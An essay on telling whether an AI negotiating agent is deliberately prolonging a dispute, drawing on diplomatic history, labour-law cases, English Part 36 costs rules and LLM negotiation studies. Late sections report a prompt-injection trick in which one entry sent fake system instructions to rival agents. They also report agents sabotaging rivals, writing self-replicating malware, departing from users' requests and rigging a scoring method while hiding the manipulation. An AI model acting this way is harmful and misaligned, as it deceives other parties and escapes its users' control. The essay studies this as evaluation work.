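Readers disagreed about how much Serbia had conceded in its reply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Serbia Responds to Austria's Ultimatum* quotes the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, who thought the reply removed "every reason for war", and the historian Christopher Clark, who calls it "a highly perfumed rejection". On this account, the Serbian ministers wanted to look like the victims of a war they welcomed. A tester who would welcome a refusal can likewise make an offer that looks generous to onlookers but falls short of what the other side asked for.

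Austria-Hungary also had a reason to doubt Serbia's promises. It told the other powers, in a letter reproduced in Books of Jeremiah's *Explanatory Letter Austrian Ultimatum to Serbia 23 July 1914*, that Serbia had made a pledge in 1909 and begun breaking it the next day. If Vienna believed this, the place in the inquiry was one of its most valuable demands, because its officials could have seen for themselves what Serbia was doing. Serbia's offer therefore did not dominate the stated demand, and we cannot tell from the refusal alone whether Austria-Hungary distrusted Serbia or wanted war.

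Other evidence suggests that Vienna wanted war. *The ultimatum*, a history of the Austrian note, concludes that Vienna tried to make its demands as unacceptable as possible. On 28 July Wilhelm suggested a way to make Serbia's offer more secure: Austro-Hungarian troops would occupy Belgrade until Serbia kept its promises. Vienna declared war that day and did not settle for the occupation. A settled wish for war, at least a limited one against Serbia, therefore explains more of Vienna's conduct than doubt about whether Serbia would keep its promises. However, the case for that wish depends more on how Vienna wrote its demands than on how it answered Serbia's reply.

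### The Soviet disarmament offer of May 1955

In the spring of 1955, the Western powers were pressing the Soviet Union to accept limits on the armed forces of the five great powers, including limits of 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet delegate resisted for weeks and then, on 10 May, announced a new proposal that included these levels. A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union had adopted several of the key proposals he and his colleagues had been urging on it (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 June 1955 vol 542 cc270-3*, 1955). That September, the United States placed a reservation on its earlier proposals, including the force levels, meaning it no longer stood by them.

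One explanation is that the Americans had never meant their proposals and had relied on the Soviet Union to refuse. The other is that they doubted whether anyone could verify a disarmament agreement.

The doubts predated the Soviet offer, so they were at least not invented to escape it. According to a chronology from the Eisenhower Library, published by ICAAD, American delegates said in March 1955, two months before the offer, that it was hard to account for all past production of nuclear material, so no plan then in sight could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that President Eisenhower had also appointed Harold Stassen to review American disarmament policy by the time the offer arrived.

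The Soviet Union had not met the whole demand either. In Hansard's *HC Deb 30 November 1955 vol 546 cc2300-1*, the British foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, said that the West had offered its force levels only as part of a comprehensive agreement with effective controls, which the Soviet Union had still not accepted. A record published by Frans Alting von Geusau shows that Western governments also feared that the political conditions the Soviet Union attached to its offer would let it put off its promises indefinitely.

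Each side then tried to change the terms of inspection. Eisenhower had proposed "open skies", under which the two countries would photograph each other's territory from the air. In October he offered to accept the ground inspection teams the Soviet Union wanted if Moscow also accepted the flights, but the Soviet Union still refused. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, the American secretary of state reported the Soviet foreign minister's view that the flights would reveal so much that they would frighten people rather than reassure them. The minister added that his government might accept them within a comprehensive plan.

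Real doubt about verification is a more plausible explanation here than doubt about performance was in 1914, because the Americans had expressed it before the offer. It doesn't fully explain the reservation, though, since a government worried about inspection could keep its proposed force levels and make them conditional on inspectors. Stassen's review might account for the change, and so might insincerity. Nobody in 1955 offered the Americans both the force levels they had proposed and the inspections they wanted, so nobody found out whether they would have signed.

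The dates are the most useful part of this case for a tester. An objection that the supplier's agent raised in week two is better evidence of a real difficulty than the same objection raised an hour after the offer of 110. The tester should therefore ask for objections, and save the answers, before the agent has any reason to expect a good offer.

### The zero option, 1981 to 1987

In 1979, NATO planned to base 572 American intermediate-range missiles in Europe in response to the Soviet Union's SS-20s. In November 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union gave up its own intermediate-range missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy missiles the Americans had not yet built.

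Many people thought Reagan's officials had designed the proposal to fail. A diplomat interviewed in ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016) recalled that it looked like an attempt to sabotage the talks. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, quotes one official who said the aim was to "make sure that those negotiations did not succeed" so that the deployments could go ahead, but other officials denied this. History News Network reports that Bud McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, thought the most plausible way to argue for deploying the missiles was to be willing to do away with them, which fits either account.

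The Soviet Union refused, and the United States began deploying its missiles in late 1983. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet side took up the zero option. According to the Office of the Historian's *Milestones*, the Reagan administration was more inclined to consider the proposal because it had originally made it. A dispute over American missile defence delayed the talks, but Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty on 8 December 1987. By the end of the three-year elimination period, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to a Brookings history of the treaty (2016).

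Accepting Reagan's 1981 zero option led to a settlement in 1987, even though many observers had taken the proposal for a trick. They may still have been right about 1981, because by 1987 the Americans had missiles in Europe to trade away and the Soviet Union had a leader they were more willing to deal with. Reagan may have wanted zero all along, come to want it later, or found it awkward to reject his own proposal in public. We would have learned much more if the Soviets had accepted in 1982, while the Americans' original reasons for the proposal still applied. A tester who wants to know whether a demand is sincere should therefore try to meet it soon after the agent makes it.

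The case also shows how hard it is to attribute a single intention to a decision that several people share. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed the zero option, told WGBH that the Americans had made a "foolish mistake" at the Reykjavik summit, where they accepted a version that let each side keep some missiles outside Europe. We would expect this criticism both from someone who sincerely wanted zero and from someone who wanted a demand the Soviet Union would never meet. If the supplier's managers disagree about the dispute, its agent may likewise be following instructions from people with different aims.

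### Employers that withdraw their own proposals

In American labour law, a party sometimes meets the other side's whole demand. The duty to bargain in good faith requires a genuine intention to agree, as Childs (2025) explains for a federal appeals court in *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board*. Lawyers call negotiating without that intention **surface bargaining**. A union that suspects it can accept all the employer's terms. An employer that wanted those terms should then sign, whereas one that wanted no contract has to find a way to avoid signing.

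In 1993, a union accepted the courier company TNT's position on three of the four issues that TNT had listed as still open, according to the judgment in *TNT USA Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, published on FindLaw. The two sides had by then negotiated for almost two years. The fourth issue concerned "walkers", who carried packages from TNT's drivers to its clients, and TNT had at most one of them. A few weeks later, TNT announced that it had reassessed its position and withdrew from most of the tentative agreements.

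TNT blamed economic conditions and a change of managers. But its business had been declining since the middle of the previous year, and it had never hinted to the union that the agreements were in danger. The judge who first heard the case found that the only significant new event was the risk, from TNT's point of view, that a contract would become inevitable. In 2000, an appeals court upheld the finding of bad faith.

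After the union's surrender, TNT refused to negotiate further, citing a petition from employees who no longer wanted the union to represent them. This refusal counts against a more innocent explanation, the information effect, in which TNT was merely bargaining hard and inferred from the surrender that the union was weak and would accept even less. An employer with that motive should want to keep talking.

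*Pittsburgh-Des Moines Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (Merrill, 1981) describes an employer that kept negotiating. The union insisted that a clause on strikes was no longer part of the company's proposal and rejected a draft that included it. The company withdrew the draft. After a legal complaint failed, the union signed the old draft and sent it back, but the company refused to sign what it had written. The court found no bad faith. The company had withdrawn the proposal weeks earlier, its bargaining position had improved since then, and it had repeatedly asked the union to meet. Without these facts, a record of offers and refusals makes the company's conduct look worse than TNT's.

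A sudden withdrawal can be innocent too. In *American Protective Services, Incorporated v. National Labor Relations Board* (Luttig, 1997), a security company withdrew an offer while the union's members were still voting on it. The company had received a petition that day to remove the union, and it wanted to reconsider terms that supported union membership. It promised a new offer within ten days, and the court held that the withdrawal was lawful.

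*The Mead Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (Scott, 1983) states the general rule that withdrawing a proposal without good cause when acceptance seems imminent is evidence of an employer's bad faith, but isn't enough to establish it alone. Mead had offered maintenance workers a raise if they trained in new skills. The union's president reported encouraging reactions and asked for more time. Mead withdrew the offer two days before the members voted to accept it, then said it would restore the offer only if the union dropped its request for arbitration on other matters.

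The court enforced an order requiring Mead to reinstate the offer for 20 days, and TNT had to restore its old proposal and sign a contract if the union accepted. The employers had already written the terms, so neither order required anyone to work out what a fair contract would contain. A tester could similarly require every proposal from the supplier's agent to stay open for a few days. An agent trying to prolong the dispute would then have to avoid making proposals the manufacturer might accept, which would be visible in the record.

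### Why tribunals look at the whole course of conduct

The rule against relying on a single act protects employers with good reasons for changing their minds. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Suffield Academy* (FindLaw), a school had tentatively agreed to a health plan for its staff. It confirmed the agreement at the start of a meeting, took a break, and came back to say that it would not provide the plan. The National Labor Relations Board found bad faith based on the combination of the sudden change, the lack of a convincing reason, the importance of the plan and the nearly complete state of the contract.

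In the Childs judgment, the hospital proposed terms that the union could not sensibly accept, so the hospital never had to reject its own terms. For 14 months it pressed for broad control over working conditions, an end to binding arbitration and a ban on strikes. Unions normally give up strikes in return for arbitration, but the hospital wanted the strike ban without the arbitration. When the union accepted 22 of 26 subsections in one of its proposals, the hospital restored nearly all of its original wording. The same parties had reached each of their two previous contracts within a week.

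In *District Hospital Partners, L.P. d/b/a The George Washington University Hospital* (McFerran, Kaplan and Prouty, 2024), the Board inferred bad faith because the hospital's package would have left workers with fewer rights than they had without any contract. In the terms used for the supplier's case, the hospital was demanding that the union accept something worse than its outside option. Any of the three demands might have been a reasonable opening position, so a tester who examined them one at a time could have missed that the package was worse than no contract. Similarly, the supplier's agent might ask for 100, a public apology and a five-year contract, each of which the manufacturer could accept alone but not with the others.

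The hospital may also have gained from the delay. After nearly two years of talks, 81 of the 156 workers signed a petition opposing the union, and the hospital stopped recognizing the union the next day.

Yet in 2021 the Board had reached the opposite conclusion about the same negotiations. A majority noted how long the talks had lasted, how many proposals the sides had exchanged and how much the union had accepted, and decided that the hospital had been bargaining hard but lawfully. The Board later set this decision aside because a member of the majority had owned shares in a fund that included the hospital's parent company, and a new panel found bad faith. The appeals court upheld the second decision in 2025, but it asked only whether substantial evidence supported the Board, not whether the judges would have decided the same way.

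Considering all the evidence therefore helps testers avoid reading too much into one refusal, but the result depends heavily on the reviewer's judgment. A tester who uses people or models to judge transcripts should have several of them do so independently and report how often they disagree.

### Penalties without motives: Part 36

Courts in England and Wales can penalize a party for refusing a settlement offer without deciding why it refused. Under Part 36 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, either side can make a formal offer to settle. If a claimant turns down a defendant's offer and wins no more than that at trial, the claimant normally has to pay the defendant's legal costs from the date the period for accepting ended. The claimant avoids this by beating the offer in money terms "by any amount, however small".

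The penalties also apply to defendants. In a case described in Forbes Solicitors' *The Power of a Part 36 Offer to Settle* (2019), a claimant offered to settle for £425,000, the defendant refused, and the court awarded £432,000. A defendant who refuses such an offer can owe up to 10% in extra damages, plus interest and a larger share of the claimant's costs. This defendant had misjudged the claim by less than 2%, so its refusal is almost no evidence of whether it wanted to prolong the case.

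According to Ashurst's *Quickguide Part 36*, the Court of Appeal once read the rules more flexibly, letting judges consider the parties' conduct when deciding whether a claimant had beaten an offer. Lawyers became less sure when the penalties would apply, and the committee responsible for the rules changed them. The change made the English system more certain, but its courts no longer ask the question that the American tribunals try to answer.

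Even an honest lack of information may not excuse a refusal in court. In *Briggs v CEF Holdings Ltd*, an injured worker received an offer of £50,000 in September 2012 and accepted it in June 2015. He argued that nobody had known how well he would recover when the offer arrived. Anthony Gold's *Court of Appeal confirms Part 36 costs consequences in new ruling* explains that the court treated this uncertainty as a normal risk of litigation. That may be a sensible way to share out legal costs, but a tester should judge a refusal by what the agent knew when it refused. If the supplier's lawyers expected 150 and the court then awarded 105, refusing 110 was a bad bet rather than evidence of deliberate prolongation.

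The long gap in Briggs also shows what can happen when an offer stays open. Suppose the manufacturer offers 110 and keeps the offer open until the trial in six months. The supplier that gained 15 a month from delay, at a cost of 3, can now collect 12 a month and take the 110 just before the trial, for a total of 182. Even if delay were worth only 10 a month, the supplier would do better to wait, though it would have accepted an offer of 110 that expired at once. A sincere supplier with no hope of a better price would lose 3 a month by waiting and should accept immediately. A standing offer can therefore reveal a small gain from delay that an expiring offer would miss. But it also rewards the delay and gives an optimistic bargainer a safe fallback while it tries for more.

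Part 36 reduces that reward because a claimant who accepts late usually has to pay the other side's legal costs for the delay. If the manufacturer spends 5 a month on lawyers, the supplier still gains 7 from each month of waiting. If it spends 15, the supplier loses 3 and should settle at once. The supplier's motive is the same in both cases, so accepting under the threat of costs shows only that delay would have cost more than it gained. A tester who wants to learn about motives should first make the offer without a penalty.

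A tester can also use Part 36's secrecy rule unchanged. Under *Part 36 Offers to Settle*, the trial judge generally must not learn the terms of an offer until the case is decided, so the offer cannot influence the award that the court later compares with it. Likewise, whoever estimates the value of the supplier's claim should not know that the manufacturer offered 110 or that the agent refused.

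## How much does a refusal by a present-day AI negotiator prove?

The National Labor Relations Board can compare an employer with others from decades of cases. A tester who sees the supplier's agent refuse 110 similarly needs to know how often an agent that isn't trying to prolong the dispute would refuse the same offer. Nobody seems to have published that figure or run the full test on AI agents. But researchers have measured how often models reach agreement in tens of thousands of negotiations where no party stood to gain from delay.

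### How often models fail to agree

The 98.9% agreement rate that Liang and Xu report seems to describe the 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. Only 24 of these ran out of rounds. The percentages for each tier imply that 23 of these 24 failures involved the three weakest models and none involved the three strongest.

Zhang and colleagues matched each of their 13 models with a scripted counterpart in 1,200 negotiations where a deal was possible. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, a deal was possible in 10,000 of the 15,000 negotiations. The table gives the share of negotiations with a possible deal that ended in agreement.

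| Setting | Who negotiated | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supply contracts, against a copy of the same model | Three strongest models | 100% |
| Supply contracts, against a copy of the same model | Three middle models | 99.9% |
| Supply contracts, against a copy of the same model | Three weakest models | 96.8% |
| Prices, against a scripted counterpart | Twelve models | 95.1% to 99.9% |
| Prices, against a scripted counterpart | GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% |
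| Prices, against a scripted counterpart | A program that barely concedes | 92.2% |
| Consumer goods, five models against one another | Each model as buyer or seller | 86.4% to 98.0% |

(Zhang and colleagues' text puts the lower end for the twelve models at 93.4%, but their table of results has nothing below 95.1%.)

In this table, GPT-4o-mini failed to settle almost half the time, even though it earned nothing when talks failed. A crude program that gave up only 1% of its remaining room with each offer did far better. GPT-4o-mini was simply bad at bargaining, but a tester who knew only that it had turned down a profitable deal might suspect a motive.

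The same model was also among the three weakest in Liang and Xu's experiment. Even if it caused all 23 failures in that group, it failed in under 10% of its 240 negotiations there, compared with 48% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The rules may explain part of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues' agents could end the talks by rejecting an offer, while Liang and Xu's could only accept or carry on until the tenth round. A tester can't assume that a failure rate from one setting holds in another.

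Bergemann and colleagues' lowest figure, 86.4%, is for Gemini-2.5-Flash as a buyer. It conceded faster than any other model and had the shortest negotiations, averaging 5.72 rounds, but it also tended to walk away. It settled only 80% of the time in the second-lowest of five price groups and 90% in the highest, where the two sides' limits were usually further apart. The models in this tournament date from 2025, and newer ones have surpassed them.

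### Why a deal rate is not a false alarm rate

A deal rate counts whole negotiations, in which an agent can refuse several good offers before accepting one, while the false alarm rate concerns the answer to a single offer.

Liang and Xu's totals show that agents can refuse most offers and still nearly always settle. Their 9,840 negotiations took 31,592 rounds, with one offer in each round. Since a negotiation can contain only one acceptance, the agents must have refused at least 69% of the offers they received. In the same game, ideal bargainers would need 1.25 rounds on average and refuse only 20% of offers.

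Many of the refused offers were probably poor, so 69% is not the false alarm rate for an offer of 110 either. It does show that a single refusal in the middle of a negotiation is ordinary. Refusing until the talks run out is much rarer, at least among strong models.

Deal rates can also make sincere agents look more obstinate than they are. A negotiation may fail because the other side was too stubborn or left too early, and the agent never received an offer as good as its own demand.

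Bergemann and colleagues' software logs each offer and answer, so someone could use such records to plot how often a model accepts offers of different quality. But the plot would stop at the agent's demand, because ordinary bargaining hardly ever produces an offer better than what the agent has asked for. If a seller asks for 100 and the buyer is willing to pay it, the buyer accepts rather than offering 110. Acceptance of offers that exceed the demand matters most here, and it will have to be measured by experiment.

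*LLM Rationalis?* comes closest to comparing models with people on this point. Four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house with the same price limits as people in an earlier experiment, $225,000 for the seller and $235,000 for the buyer. Neither the models nor the people had a reason to stall, and they took about the same number of turns. People averaged 5.6, and the models took between 5.0 and 6.2.

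The paper also scores rigidity from 0 to 1. A negotiator scores near 1 if it makes its concessions in one short burst and otherwise keeps its offer unchanged. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, close to the 0.72 for human sellers, but only 0.22 as a buyer. A tester who measured the model only as a buyer would have badly underestimated its rigidity as a seller.

### Refusals that come from instructions and training

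An agent's owner can make it refuse more without wanting the dispute to continue. Liang and Xu told their agents how much value a deal would lose with each round of delay. When both sides lost 10% a round, negotiations lasted 3.39 rounds on average. When the buyer lost 60% a round instead, they lasted 2.63. The agents settled sooner when delay reduced the deal's value more, as we would expect if they were refusing in order to get better terms. Even so, they took about twice as long as ideal bargainers would have.

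An owner may misstate the cost of delay in its agent's instructions. A supplier that badly needs cash might tell its agent that waiting costs nothing, hoping that a patient agent will get a better price. The agent would then reject offers that the supplier should accept, even though neither would be trying to prolong the dispute.

Other instructions can also lead agents to refuse offers. Bergemann and colleagues gave all their agents negotiating advice, which included opening aggressively and making smaller concessions over time. Some of the agents' refusals therefore came from following this advice.

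Training can also lower a model's deal rate. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open-weight models to imitate successful negotiators, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them reach fewer deals. Further training that rewarded the models for their results against GPT-4.1 brought the deal rates back up but reversed some of the increase in their share. Neither stage gave the models a reason to value a dispute.

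Instructions can also change how often an agent accepts an offer without much changing how well it does. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic ran agents for 201 employees in Project Swap, the book-trading experiment. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also supposed to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did only slightly better, but Clubic reports that the more considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. A tester who looked only at the scores would have missed this difference.

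### The ruthless agent that others refused

The largest collection of AI negotiations so far comes from a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their co-authors organized. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then met one another in over 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. A high proportion of its negotiations ended in impasse.

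However, the refusals came from other agents, which routinely walked away from the ruthless one. A tester who only counted failed negotiations would have blamed the ruthless agent for obstructing deals that it was clumsily trying to win. The agents that left had no known wish for conflict either, and were apparently reacting to how the ruthless agent treated them.

Friendly agents generally did better, but a friendly agent could also bargain hard. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It was good at reaching agreements and claiming value for itself.

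Another entry, the overall winner "NegoMate", worked out its priorities and the point at which it would walk away before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. If a supplier's agent keeps notes like these, the supplier can test it by looking up the threshold it wrote down before anyone made an offer. Refusing 110 is more suspicious if the agent wrote 70 than if it wrote 120, although the offer itself may have led the agent to change its threshold.

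"Inject+Voss" sent the other agent messages that looked like system instructions, asking it to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising that nobody would see the answer. The trick worked well. Developers will presumably teach their agents to resist such tricks, and an agent on guard against them may also distrust an unexpectedly generous offer. Anthropic is already considering how suspicious its agents should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", according to the Financial Times report that Realtid relays. The level of suspicion it chooses will affect how often sincere agents refuse such offers.

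### Refusals from a weak position

A refusal usually attracts attention because the party refusing stands to lose by it. Turning down an offer of 110 looks much stranger from a nearly bankrupt supplier with a weak case than from a rich supplier with a strong one.

That reasoning is less reliable with some models. *LLM Rationalis?* varied how good each side's alternative was and how much time pressure it faced. These differences had little effect on how the models mostly behaved. Weak sellers still opened at the top of the range, and apart from GPT-4.1-nano, the models were about as rigid in weak positions as in strong ones, or more rigid. An agent built on one of these models might refuse a good offer because it had not taken its own desperate position into account.

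All four models are small and well behind today's best, so current agents may respond more sensibly. A tester can check this by giving copies of the agent the same offer but different outside options. If the agent refuses 110 equally often whether it expects 60 or 20 from the court, the amount it gives up by refusing is weak evidence of how much it wants something else.

### Agents in open conflict

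The experiments so far involved bargaining over prices and terms, but Anthropic has also observed conflict between its models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that behavior harmless in one agent could add up to serious failures when many agents interact. In some of its experiments, agents with conflicting instructions worked on the same task with no way to coordinate.

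According to Inc. Russia, the agents came to believe that the others were obstructing them on purpose and turned to sabotage. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* reports that their methods included shutting down one another's programs, disabling rival accounts and writing malware that copied itself.

Inc. Russia reports that agents running on Mythos 5 settled 98% of these conflicts by truce, while those running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly used force. The outlet says the older models failed to consider the other agents' goals and kept escalating to finish their own task.

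On that account, the agents fought to finish their tasks. An agent that sabotages its rivals to finish a job does not necessarily want a conflict, just as an agent that refuses 80 to get 100 does not necessarily want a long dispute. A tester could check this by giving each agent its own copy of the project, so that it could finish without interference. An agent that cared only about the task should then stop attacking the others. If it kept attacking, its behaviour would need another explanation, which might be fear of the others rather than a desire for conflict.

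In some of the truces, three agents agreed to hold a tournament in which the losers would stand down, even if that meant departing from their users' requests. In a few of these, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a scoring method that looked neutral but favored itself, and took care that the others would not see it as manipulation. A tester who counted truces would have recorded a settlement, although the agent was still trying to win.

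### What one refusal does to the odds

Suppose that 1% of agents in disputes like the supplier's are deliberately prolonging them. If the manufacturer offers 110, 90% of those prolonging the dispute would refuse, and so would 5% of the others, for the innocent reasons described in earlier sections.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are deliberately prolonging a dispute. If 90 of them refuse the offer, and so do 495 of the other 9,900, then 90 of the 585 refusing agents, or about 15%, are deliberate prolongers. A refusal therefore raises the probability of deliberate prolongation from 1% to about 15%, but an innocent explanation is still more than five times as likely.

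If half of the sincere agents would refuse, 4,950 of them join the 90 deliberate prolongers who refuse. The chance that a refusing agent is prolonging the conflict deliberately then falls to 1.8%, so the tester learns almost nothing from a refusal. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate of 48% shows that a model can be this unreliable, at least over a whole negotiation.

The 90% is a guess, because nobody has measured how often AI agents that want to prolong a dispute refuse a generous offer. In the false negotiations experiment with students, seven of the nine pairs with a false negotiator (78%) ended without agreement, but none of those students received such an offer. Changing the 90% has little effect on the answer, which is 14% with 78% and 17% with 100%. Halving the false alarm rate to 2.5% has a much larger effect, raising the answer to 27%. Testers should therefore put most of their effort into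 measuring how sincere agents respond.

Liang and Xu's experiments give a rough idea of how much more persistent refusal proves than a single refusal. If sincere agents refuse 69% of ordinary offers, refusing one raises the chance of prolongation from 1% to 1.3%. But all 720 negotiations between copies of the strongest models ended in a deal, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%. If the rate is 0.4%, and 90% of prolongers would also hold out to the end, never settling raises the chance of prolongation from 1% to 69%.

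This comparison assumes that a real dispute resembles the experiment, in which both sides made concessions and neither could go to court. A supplier that can get 60 by going to trial has less reason to settle, so its agent would reach agreement less often.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 1%. If the tester knows that the supplier profits from the delay, it may be reasonable to start at 10%, and the same refusal then raises the figure to 67%. A tester should report the starting figure along with the result, because two people who agree about the test can still reach opposite conclusions about the agent if they start from different figures.

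### Why asking again adds less than it seems

Suppose the agent refuses 110 a second time. If the two refusals are independent, 81 of the 100 prolongers would refuse twice, compared with about 25 of the 9,900 others. The chance that the agent is a prolonger rises to 77%.

Refusals are independent in this sense only if a sincere agent's first refusal is no evidence of whether it will refuse again. This would be true if sincere agents refused only through random lapses, but not if they refused because of something that stays the same, such as an ambiguous clause in the offer. In that case, the agents that misread the clause would refuse every time, and the rest would accept every time. The last column of the table assumes that 5% of sincere agents and 90% of prolongers always refuse.

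| Refusals in a row | Sincere agents refuse 5% of the time, at random | Sincere agents refuse 50% of the time, at random | The same 5% of sincere agents always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 2 | 77% | 3.2% | 15% |
| 3 | 98% | 5.6% | 15% |

The true value will usually lie between those in the columns. If 4% of sincere agents always refuse and the others refuse only by chance, repeating the offer rules out the chance refusals but can't distinguish the 4% from agents that are prolonging the conflict. The probability of prolongation therefore stays below 19%, however many times the tester repeats the offer.

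Running a hundred copies of one agent has the same limitation, because the copies share the same transcript, instructions, offer wording and opening price. The opening price strongly affected the final deals in Cosentino and colleagues' study of car sales.

A tester can reword the offer, or give the agent the same choice in a dispute about something else, with a different opening price. If the agent still refuses after these changes, that is better evidence than a refusal in response to a single prompt.

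The model's own bargaining habits are harder to rule out as the cause of a refusal. Zhang and colleagues sorted their models into five bargaining styles, from those that accept readily to one they call "refuser". Each model's behavior varied much less across six kinds of counterpart than behavior varied between models, and no model moved from one style to another. An agent running on a model that habitually refuses could therefore turn down good offers in twenty different disputes, all because of that habit.

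Control agents running on the same model share its negotiating habits, so they can show whether a refusal comes from them. If the control agents accept an offer of 110 while the supplier's agent refuses it, those habits cannot explain the difference.

Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute for this comparison. When Cosentino and colleagues made agents state what they wanted in return before each offer, individual moves looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. An agent can likewise give a convincing reason for a refusal that had little to do with why it refused.

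### What an acceptance leaves open

With the original figures, 10 of the 100 prolongers and 9,405 of the others would accept the 110. An agent that accepts therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being a prolonger, down from 1%.

That result depends heavily on the guess that 90% of prolongers would refuse, though the guess made little difference after a refusal. Prolongers who gain from delay would still accept a large enough offer, and 110 may be enough. If only 30% of prolongers would refuse, 70 of the 100 would accept. The chance that a negotiator who accepted was a prolonger would then be 0.7%, so the tester would have learned very little from the acceptance.

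An acceptance can also be a mistake. When Bergemann and colleagues ran negotiations with no room for a profitable deal, sellers running on GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss 11.5% of the time to OpenAI's o3, a skilled and aggressive bargainer, though stronger sellers mostly resisted. Bergemann and colleagues also cite 2024 research in which models often accepted offers worse than others available to them. An agent that gives in this easily might accept 110 even if its owner had told it to stall.

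Finally, accepting 110 ends only this dispute. If the supplier wants to keep the manufacturer's lawyers busy, its agent can take the money and file a new claim next month.
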